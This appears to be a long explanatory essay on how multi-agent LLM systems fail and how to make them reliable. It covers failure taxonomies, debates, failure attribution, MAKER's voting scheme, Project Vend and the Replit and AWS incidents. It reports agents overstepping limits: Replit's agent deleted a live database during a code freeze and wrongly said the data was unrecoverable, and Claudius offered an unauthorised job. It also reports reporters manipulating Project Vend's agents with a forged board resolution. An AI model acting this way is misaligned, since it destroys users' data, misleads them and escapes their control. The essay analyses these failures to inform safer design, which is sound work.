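People usually quote the gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, which come from only 32 small programs. ChatDev originally succeeded on 8, then on 11 with clearer roles and 13 with the new structure, which still failed on 19. In the case most favorable to the new structure, it solved the original 8 and five more. A result this one-sided would still occur about 6% of the time if each version were equally likely to win on a program where they differed. The loop also let ChatDev do more work on each program, which may explain part of the gain.

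In the AG2 results with GPT-4, better instructions added five points and a separate verifier added less than one. A builder who wants more checking should probably try asking the existing agents to do it before adding another.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove all 14 types of failure. They compare teams of agents with human organisations, which can fail badly when poorly structured, even if every member is capable. They draw on research into organisations that do dangerous work reliably, where people keep to their roles but defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Agents break these norms when they take over a superior's decision or don't ask a better-informed colleague.

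The repairs support part of this argument, because performance improved without a change of model, but they don't show that the failures would have persisted with a better model. The group names can mislead. "System design" includes ignoring a stated requirement and repeating completed steps, which together make up 27.5 of the group's 44.2 points. A more capable model might well do both less often in an unchanged system. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Cemri and colleagues for the claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than the limits of the model, but the labels behind that percentage describe what happened in a run and don't identify which of these caused it.

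The original study's comparisons also qualify the conjecture, since the number and mix of failures changed when the researchers ran the same framework on a different model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, too, a strong model working alone fixed more software bugs than a weak model helped by a team.

Recent results suggest that some of the same failures persist in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to runs of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found incorrect verification far more often in failed runs than in successful ones. None of these models is among the strongest now available. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting test used a strong model throughout, so it can't show how a better model would change the results. A direct test would run ChatDev and MetaGPT unchanged on the original tasks with a leading 2026 model.

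The conjecture is most convincing where the design keeps information from an agent. The grant office's letter-drafting agent, for example, had no way to know that the applicant's husband was dead. A better model might ask more often who should receive a letter, but only if the office lets it ask. In the phone agent's case, by contrast, a better model might have explained why the login failed.

### Debates that don't recover

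Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that discuss the same question over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and coding, and analysed the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The agents used openly available models, some of them small.

Failures to recover from or correct a mistake appeared in 94.9% of these debates. The figure is high partly because the debates were selected for ending with the wrong answer, which almost by definition means a mistake went uncorrected. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative because its annotation did not use the final outcome.

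| Problem in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were about equally common in failed and successful debates, and 91.2% of the successful ones contained at least one problem. The two groups differed much more in what followed the mistakes. Many failed debates went wrong in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.79 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as in comparable debates. In this form of error propagation, the agents have evidence against the mistake but don't use it.

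The design comparisons cast some doubt on assigning roles as a way to reduce failures. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures, and increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce them. A hierarchy stopped agents from switching back and forth between answers, but the final answers were wrong about as often. But letting agents look things up reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

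Roles may still matter more in ChatDev, where a programmer and a tester do different work, than in a debate where every agent answers the same question. But the result should worry a council that gives its agents elaborate job descriptions but withholds most of the file. It could instead let a checking agent read the whole application but not change the record.

Teams running on a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots. This somewhat supports Drexler's preference for diverse critics.

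### Agents under one organisation

An organisation that controls all its agents avoids some dangers, such as outside agents with hostile aims, but can still have these failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways agents under common control can fail. The team wrote the guidance for the Gradient Institute, with support from the Australian government.

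Three of the six are already familiar. *Cascading reliability failures* are mistakes that spread from one agent to others, like the misread wage. *Inter-agent communication failures* include endless loops like the repeated login. In *monoculture collapse*, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

*Conformity bias* is a separate danger because it can affect agents that don't share a weakness. One checker correctly reads the wage as weekly, sees that two others have called it monthly, and changes its answer. The office could reduce this risk by recording each checker's answer before it sees the others' answers, much as a clinician in Everett and colleagues' trial could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

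An agent has a *deficient theory of mind* when it acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. The orchestrator might ask for "the relevant rules" without mentioning the eviction because it assumes the rule-finding agent has read about it. Finally, *mixed motive dynamics* arise when agents have sensible goals that conflict. If the council tunes one agent to finish quickly and another to keep summaries short, both can meet their targets while the official learns less about each applicant.

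Reid and colleagues report no experiment showing how common the six failure modes are. They advise organisations to test in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences, because good results from each agent alone don't establish that the whole system is safe. They leave it to the organisation to judge how severe each failure is. The shares in Cemri and colleagues' table don't reflect severity either, because a fixed word list in a Wordle game counts as much as any other failure, however little harm it does.

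### Finding the agent and the step

Ibrahim and Li argued for recording every handoff so that an investigator could see what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can do this from a log. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, most assembled automatically and one, Magentic-One, designed by hand.

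Three experts identified the responsible agent and the *decisive error* in each failure. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have made the run succeed. If a run had several such errors, the experts chose the earliest. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

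GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the experts' answers in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The table averages the results over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |
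| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's two headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than guessing when it had to name the step. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and the methods almost never found the right step in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

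The results were more useful taken together. Across Magentic-One's failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. The grant office could therefore use a model to decide which agent to improve first, even if it couldn't trust the model's explanation of why a particular applicant was refused.

### A fuller log

Zhang and colleagues' logs recorded what agents wrote, but not everything they received. If a summary omits the violent partner, the log can't show whether the summarising agent overlooked her or never received the statement. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures couldn't be traced reliably for this reason.

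A new collection of 220 failures has full records, including each agent's instructions, inputs and tools. The main method lets a model search the record for the agent and step responsible for the failure. Using full records raised its accuracy from 54% to 66% for the agent and from 17% to 30% for the step. A version that could also change and rerun parts of the task reached 67% and 33%. Without the correct answer to the task, which an office investigating a disputed grant would often lack, it found the agent in 61% of cases and the step in 28%.

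Full records are clearly worth keeping, but modular systems are still much harder to trace than they look in diagrams. In Magentic-One, the main method found the decisive step in 52% of cases when that step came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Magentic-One's failures were concentrated in the early steps, when the orchestrator planned and assigned the work, and errors there may show no effect until much later.

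The study also included SWE-Agent, which uses one agent with separate components for planning and using tools. The main method found the right step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two systems with several agents. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed, but there is no sign here that dividing work among separate agents makes a failure easier to locate than keeping good records of a single agent.

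A grant office with four agents in a fixed order should find tracing easier. An investigator can compare the wage at each handoff with the payslip, and has four places to look instead of 100. The models tested for this work included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and stronger ones may do better. But even a complete record of messages may not show which information an agent used. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) therefore proposes building traceability into how agents generate text, so that an investigator could identify which agent produced what without relying only on a log.

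### Who gets the blame

The two collections use different definitions of responsibility. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later component if its explicit job was to catch an earlier mistake and it missed it.

Under the first definition, the extraction agent is responsible for the misread wage. Under the second, the official is responsible if her duties include checking the income against the payslip, because the office could still have corrected the figure until she signed. Both answers can help the office prevent the error, since it could improve the extraction or give her more time to check it. But using the second definition to assign blame would mean blaming the only person in the workflow for most of the agents' mistakes, including those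 in the 35 cases a day she had no time to read in full.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether each failure has a single responsible step, and provides logs of failures that have several valid explanations. The refusal caused by back pay fits this view, since any of three agents could have prevented it while staying within its scope. Multiple valid explanations may also account for some of the low accuracy scores, because a model that names a different but defensible step gets no credit. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, the experts agreed less about which step was responsible than about which agent was (0.64 against 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). An investigator who treats the first plausible step as the cause could repair one agent and leave the other two unchanged.

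## A million steps without an error: splitting plus voting

Mistakes are hard to trace back through a long run, so a builder may prefer to catch each one at the step where it occurs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by having several agents answer every step and vote. Their system, MAKER, completed 1,048,575 consecutive steps without an error. Most of the team works for Cognizant, an IT services company.

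The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to know how long language models can follow instructions without an error.

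Models working alone fail on long tasks. In earlier tests by Apple researchers, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Models fail even when they are given the method. For *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers gave models an explicit rule for a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

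### One move per agent

In MAKER, each agent makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, and ordinary code copies both into the next agent's prompt. This avoids the loss of context that Yan described, because the next agent needs no other information about the earlier moves, even if there were half a million of them.

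In this strategy, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it. Otherwise, the agent makes the only legal move with another disk.

At least three agents answer each step, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The code discards any answer that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens and asks for another. It rejects malformed answers even though many would be easy to repair, because Meyerson and colleagues found that an agent that breaks the format has often lost track of the puzzle. About one in ten answers above roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. In one long answer, the agent made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it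 reached the limit.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer to choose from. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k* after *w* wrong votes. It contains *w* + *k* right votes, so its probability is

*p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ.

Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins by *k*, with probability

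*p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ.

The second probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the first, whatever *w* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the wrong answer's total chance of winning is also ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the right answer's. The two chances add up to 1, which means that the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If steps are also independent, the chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the results for 1,048,575 steps when agents are right 99% of the time.

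| Lead needed (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long would need only one extra vote of lead for the same chance of success.

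The same reasoning explains why MAKER splits the work so finely. An agent that makes 1,000 moves in one go, each with a 1% risk of error, gets the whole list right about once in 23,000 attempts, so matching correct lists would almost never appear. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with the same lead, giving each agent 100 moves costs about 2.7 times as much as giving it one, and 1,000 moves costs about 23,000 times as much.

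### The models and the bill

Before the full run, the team measured how often various models got a single step wrong and projected what a 95% chance of a perfect run would cost. These are some of the results:

| Model | Wrong answers | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
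| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | No lead works | – |

They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. The openly available gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable, a problem for a run that needs more than three million answers. The $3,500 is a projected cost.

The run had no errors, and it would also have had none under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes. This is only one run of one puzzle, but any of its million steps could have gone wrong, and GPT-4.1 mini on its own would have made its first mistake after about 450 steps on average.

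### What the researchers supplied

The researchers wrote the strategy for solving the puzzle into every prompt, so the agents did not have to work it out. They also defined a step as one move and chose what each agent would see. They could calculate the right answer to every step in advance, which made it easy to compare models and set the voting lead. They defend the strategy by noting that language models suggest it most often when nobody provides one.

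Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *insight*, finding a plan, from *execution*, carrying it out, and say they tested only execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan, though the company also imagines millions of such agents in hospitals, factories and government systems. MAKER is an extreme case of splitting work without delegating any decisions, since the two rules allow exactly one move in every position.

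In a smaller experiment, agents did some of the splitting. They repeatedly broke a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on each split and on the results. With enough votes, the system correctly solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a modest step towards having agents find a plan, because each problem still has a single right answer that a calculator can confirm.

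### The same mistake several times

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Each peg appeared in the prompt as a list of disks from bottom to top, and one list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. Some agents mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg, on top of disk 2.

These agents proposed the same illegal move but wrote down two different positions, so MAKER counted their votes separately. If it had compared only the moves, it would have added the wrong votes together. Both wrong answers passed the format check, which confirmed that all 20 disks were present but not that the move was legal. A few more lines of code to check legality would have caught them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) points out that MAKER's votes are repeated random attempts, not a fixed test of the answer.

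Before the full run, the team checked for shared mistakes by giving GPT-4.1 mini the same 10,000 steps twice. No step went wrong both times, which was encouraging but not conclusive, because each test would have contained only about 22 mistakes. If every mistake had a 10% chance of recurring, the second test would still have shown no repeats about one time in ten. In the full run, when the researchers counted long answers and repaired malformed ones, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than if errors were independent. Discarding long and malformed answers removed some of these shared mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues consider that more important than the small effect on the average error rate.

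The calculation fails if the agents' errors are even slightly correlated. Suppose agents are right 99% of the time, but one mistake in 100 comes from something in the prompt that misleads every agent that reads it. Then one step in 10,000 goes wrong, or about 105 steps in the whole run, however large a lead the vote requires.

When most agents make the same mistake on a step, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. If only 40% of agents find the right answer, it wins 23% of the time when it needs a three-vote lead and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead, so one such step makes a perfect run unlikely.

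*LEAD* (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of counters have to change places. Most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 went wrong more than half the time in the larger puzzles. The errors were consistent, so voting failed however many votes were taken. In the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle Meyerson and colleagues chose, o4-mini's error rate never rose above 8% with up to 12 disks, so the steps in that puzzle are unusually even in difficulty. The hard steps often differed between models, which suggests that a mixed group of models might get past some of them.

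*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split in a long calculation of MD5, a function that turns any data into a short code. One model kept track of the steps while workers did the arithmetic. Voting removed almost all of the workers' errors but did nothing about the tracking model's errors, which caused most of the failed runs. One of these, a jump from 40 to 48, occurred at the same place each time.

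### How much is agreement worth?

Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same model share blind spots. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines runs in which repeated answers from one model agree on a wrong answer, so agreement stops being a useful sign of confidence.

Different models help, but less than their number suggests. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, a common formula for the number of independent models they are worth is

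*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that more accurate models tend to make the same errors, as do models from the same developer. So a builder who replaces weak voters with strong ones gets fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be common to all the voters.

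Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

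In favour of voting, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a majority vote across different models can pick out correct answers better than models trained to grade each step of an argument. According to the paper, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are not strongly correlated.

Agents can make the same error because they share a source, as well as because they share a weakness. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, warns that a large majority may reflect a single mistake if every agent worked from the same faulty search result. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' agent systems, lists this as "false corroboration from shared provenance". If the grant office's payslip doesn't state whether £450 is a weekly or a monthly wage, having ten agents read it is little better than having one. A bank statement showing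 four payments a month would settle the question.

### What a vote cannot settle

Meyerson and colleagues mention the delivery of social benefits among the large tasks that depend on precise execution. Parts of the grant office's work fit their method. For example, several agents could each read the rent from a tenancy agreement, and code could compare the figures.

Voting works only if a step has a right answer and agents give that answer more often than any particular wrong one. Code, or something equally reliable, must also be able to tell when two answers are the same. Deciding whether a man was reckless to lend his savings to his brother fails the first condition, because two careful officials could read the same file and disagree without either making a mistake that a third official's vote could correct.

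A vote would still produce a result. If a model recommends refusing this man in 60% of attempts, a vote that requires a lead of ten ends in refusal 98% of the time. The official would see a decisive margin even though the model recommended refusal only slightly more often than not. If the money runs out after 50 grants, agents could vote on which of two families deserves the last one, but the vote would measure how the model tends to rank them. The council would still have to decide whether it agrees with that ranking.

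The individual votes would be more useful to her than the winner, because a split means the case may be ambiguous or the summary unclear. She can't conclude from a unanimous vote, though, that it is safe to skim.

### Invoices, contracts and proofs

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply splitting and voting to invoices, customer support and contracts. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. Five agents running on a mixture of small models answer each step, and software groups answers with similar meanings. If no group is large enough, the system adds as many as eight more agents. Patel and colleagues claim 3.4 errors per million steps, the standard for which the Six Sigma method of quality control is known.

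They don't state how many steps they tested, and checking such a low error rate would take millions of steps. According to their appendix, the error rates follow from the formula for independent votes, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. The calculation is also wrong. With 13 agents that each err 5% of the time, the formula gives about one error per million, not 3.4. Under the published rule, three matching answers out of five settle a step, so the system would never call in extra agents when three of the first five make the same mistake.

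Correlated errors make the claim even less plausible. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between errors from different model families. With that correlation, their formula gives an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. For 13 agents, the system could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. They put the limit at 0.99 because they rearranged the formula incorrectly.

One of their examples shows a better use for disagreement. Five agents split three to two on whether a security problem was "critical" or "high", and adding four more agents produced a six-to-three majority for "critical". The split also prompted a person to review the case. Patel and colleagues accept that voting fails on ambiguous tasks and is less suitable for subjective ones. Much of customer support is ambiguous or subjective.

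Other builders have made long business workflows more reliable without voting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Sight Harness*, describe a system at the telecoms company ZTE in which fixed code controls the order of the steps and tests each result before the next step starts. People must approve any change to the workflow or to the knowledge it uses. With the same language model, the share of test cases completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%, across 120 cases from one workflow of more than 200 steps. The completed cases could still contain errors, and the system missed 7% of what it should have found when it analysed scenarios. ZTE also evaluated its own product. Still, tests of this kind can catch a mistake that every agent makes, if someone has written a test for it.

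Research tasks rarely have a known division into steps, and their answers rarely match word for word. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for mathematics and theoretical computer science, therefore has agents propose strategies and proofs, criticise them, and combine the proposals and critiques into new attempts. It contributed to several new results. A majority vote would have worked poorly in its place, because a correct proof may start from an idea that only one agent had.

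## Agents left with consequential choices: a shop and a live database

Few steps in running a shop have a single right answer that agents could vote on. Someone has to decide what to stock, whom to believe and when to refuse a customer. In 2025, Anthropic began leaving such choices to its own models in Project Vend, a small shop in its San Francisco office set up with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems.

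The first shopkeeper was a single agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs refilled the fridge. Anthropic reported that it lost money. It sold tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes. When one employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

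### A manager running on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with three agents. Claudius still ran the shop, now on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for agents. In one message, Seymour required that all financial decisions get its approval and ruled out profit margins below 50%.

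Anthropic wanted Seymour to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer but approved roughly 89% of the total.

On a $20 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $5 and a full refund costs $20, so one extra refund cancels the saving from avoiding four discounts. Anyone who tracked only the discounts would have thought the manager was a success. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money in spite of the manager.

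Anthropic attributes this to the two agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many of its blind spots. Correlated errors of this kind also limit voting. Anthropic traces many of the shop's troubles to training that makes models helpful, which led them to treat customers as an obliging friend would. Seymour had the same training, so it was also too accommodating to restrain Claudius well.

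The agents also missed the same facts. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem, and Seymour drafted the terms. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour's job was mostly to push for sales. A second copy of the model might have been more useful with a different job, such as checking every new kind of deal for legal problems.

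The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and staff arrived to find messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually got this under control with firmer prompts.

### Procedures and separate jobs

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it can't say how much each change contributed. It considers one of the most effective to be a fixed procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. Claudius's quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also see what the shop had paid for each item and collect the customer's money before ordering.

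Clothius was a more successful addition than Seymour. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a clearly separate role. It had its own products and tools, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Seymour mainly gave a second opinion on choices that Claudius had already considered.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. This may be partly because the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had begun to tire of haggling.

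Claudius had no access to a payment system, so every purchase had to go through a human. Other powers were less clearly defined. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When a colleague objected, Claudius replied that the offer would need the chief executive's approval anyway. The approval step hadn't stopped it from making the offer, and an employee who took the offer seriously could have started work.

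Claudius was also easily confused about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this and then announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to restore Seymour.

### A false board of directors

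Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to the newspaper's account in the AI Incident Database. Losses passed $1,000 within three weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that adding Seymour didn't solve the problems. The journalists faked a board resolution, and both agents accepted it.

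Ordinary customers would put less effort into this, so the losses are a poor guide to what a shop should expect. The forged resolution is more informative because both agents judged authority from documents supplied by the people claiming it. A second agent with the same evidence was unlikely to do better. Andon Labs could have kept a list of the people entitled to give orders, tied to their logins and outside the agents' control. Ordinary code could then have rejected the resolution, however official it looked.

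### An AI manager and a late employee

Andon Labs has since opened similar but larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that each has a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customers and logistics. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says the businesses have no human decision-makers. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to run a profitable shop, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026. Luna chose the employees, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab if Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

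In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The lab eventually told Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

LobsterBlog, a newsletter summarising a report in TIME, describes a larger role for the lab in the dismissal. It says Luna first recommended a formal warning and switched to dismissal only after a human manager asked a leading question. It also says Luna had reassured late employees on all 27 occasions, whereas *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings.

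If the newsletter is right, people raised the question, steered the answer and acted on it, so a decision attributed to Luna may have been made largely by people. The usual worry about human approval points is the reverse, that a person signs off on a decision a machine made. Petersson defended the dismissal by saying that the employee had broken a clearly stated policy, and said the lab would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical choice. That is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't establish who chose dismissal over a warning, which an employee would need to know to contest the decision.

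After five months, Luna's balance had fallen to $61,186, according to LobsterBlog. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report from September that the shop was still losing money. These figures are weak evidence of Luna's skill as a manager. The lease costs $7,500 a month, so if the rent came out of the same budget, it would account for $37,500 of the $38,814 drop.

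### A code freeze at Replit

Project Vend was an experiment whose organisers expected mistakes. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying to build a working product. In July 2025 he was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by his account had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

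Lemkin published the agent's replies on the social network X. When he asked what had happened, it wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database, though an agent's own account of its reasons is weak evidence. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A user who believed the agent might have given up on records that could be recovered. Lemkin also complained that the agent had earlier filled a database with 4,000 invented people.

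Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating each customer's development database from the live one. An agent building a new feature would then be changing a copy, and a mistaken deletion wouldn't affect the customer's real records. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code, and noted that they could restore a project from backups.

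Lemkin had concluded that users of such tools couldn't enforce a freeze. He could only write a message and hope that the agent would follow it. The separate database removes the most dangerous consequence of a lapse during development, but a badly designed change can still damage live data when someone publishes the new version. The owner's judgement is most useful at that point, and he needs to see what the change will do to the records before he approves it.

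### Amazon's explanation of an outage

Amazon gave a different kind of explanation for a failure at its cloud business, AWS. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a service had been down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Its sources said the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied publicly that user error, not AI, had caused the interruption. It had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Misconfigured access controls had given an engineer's role broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The company added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

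The two accounts are compatible. An agent may have picked a drastic solution, and the permissions allowed it to go ahead. Amazon is right that the same permissions would have let a person do the damage. But organisations have often given experienced engineers more access than a task requires, assuming they will hesitate before deleting a live system. An agent working under an engineer's role gets the same access without having earned that trust, so excess permissions that posed little risk when only people used them can become dangerous.

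### Instructed and enforced limits

Lemkin's freeze was an *instructed* limit, text telling an agent what not to do. Such a limit works only if the agent still has the text, interprets it correctly and follows it. An *enforced* limit works even if the agent does none of these things, because software outside the agent blocks the action or the agent lacks the access to perform it. Builders can tell the two apart by having the agent attempt the forbidden action in a safe copy of the system.

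| Limit | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing during the freeze (Replit) | Instructed | The agent erased live data |
| Work only on a development database (Replit's repair) | Enforced | Replit introduced it after the deletion |
| Get the manager's approval for financial decisions (Project Vend) | Instructed | The manager approved about eight of every nine requests for leniency |
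| Make no payments (Project Vend) | Enforced | A person remained involved in every purchase |

Instructions are still useful. The procedure that made Claudius's quotes realistic was an instruction, and better prompts also reduced its unwise discounts. A pricing mistake cost the shop a few dollars, and nobody could have written code to prevent every way of being too generous. But an instruction is poor protection against a single mistake that can't be undone.

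Builders can often enforce part of an instructed limit through the agent's tools. Anthropic showed Claudius what each item had cost, but a pricing tool could also have rejected any price below that cost. The tool would have had to cover refunds and store credits too, which rose when discounts fell, because limiting one action is of little use if the agent can get the same result through another.

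Enforcement depends on sensible settings, as Amazon's explanation shows. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists who use agents to run computations on shared clusters. Each agent runs under its user's identity, with a new credential that the system issues for each session. The cluster can trace every job to a person and refuses anything that person isn't allowed to do. The system also has approval controls for actions that change something.

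This protects other scientists from the agent better than it protects the user, whose own files and computing time the agent can still access. A stricter design would give the agent less authority than its user has, following the rule that authority should shrink when someone passes it on. Thareja and colleagues tested the system through case studies, including the reconstruction of an image of a black hole. These show that the mechanisms work as intended, but not how many harmful actions they prevent.

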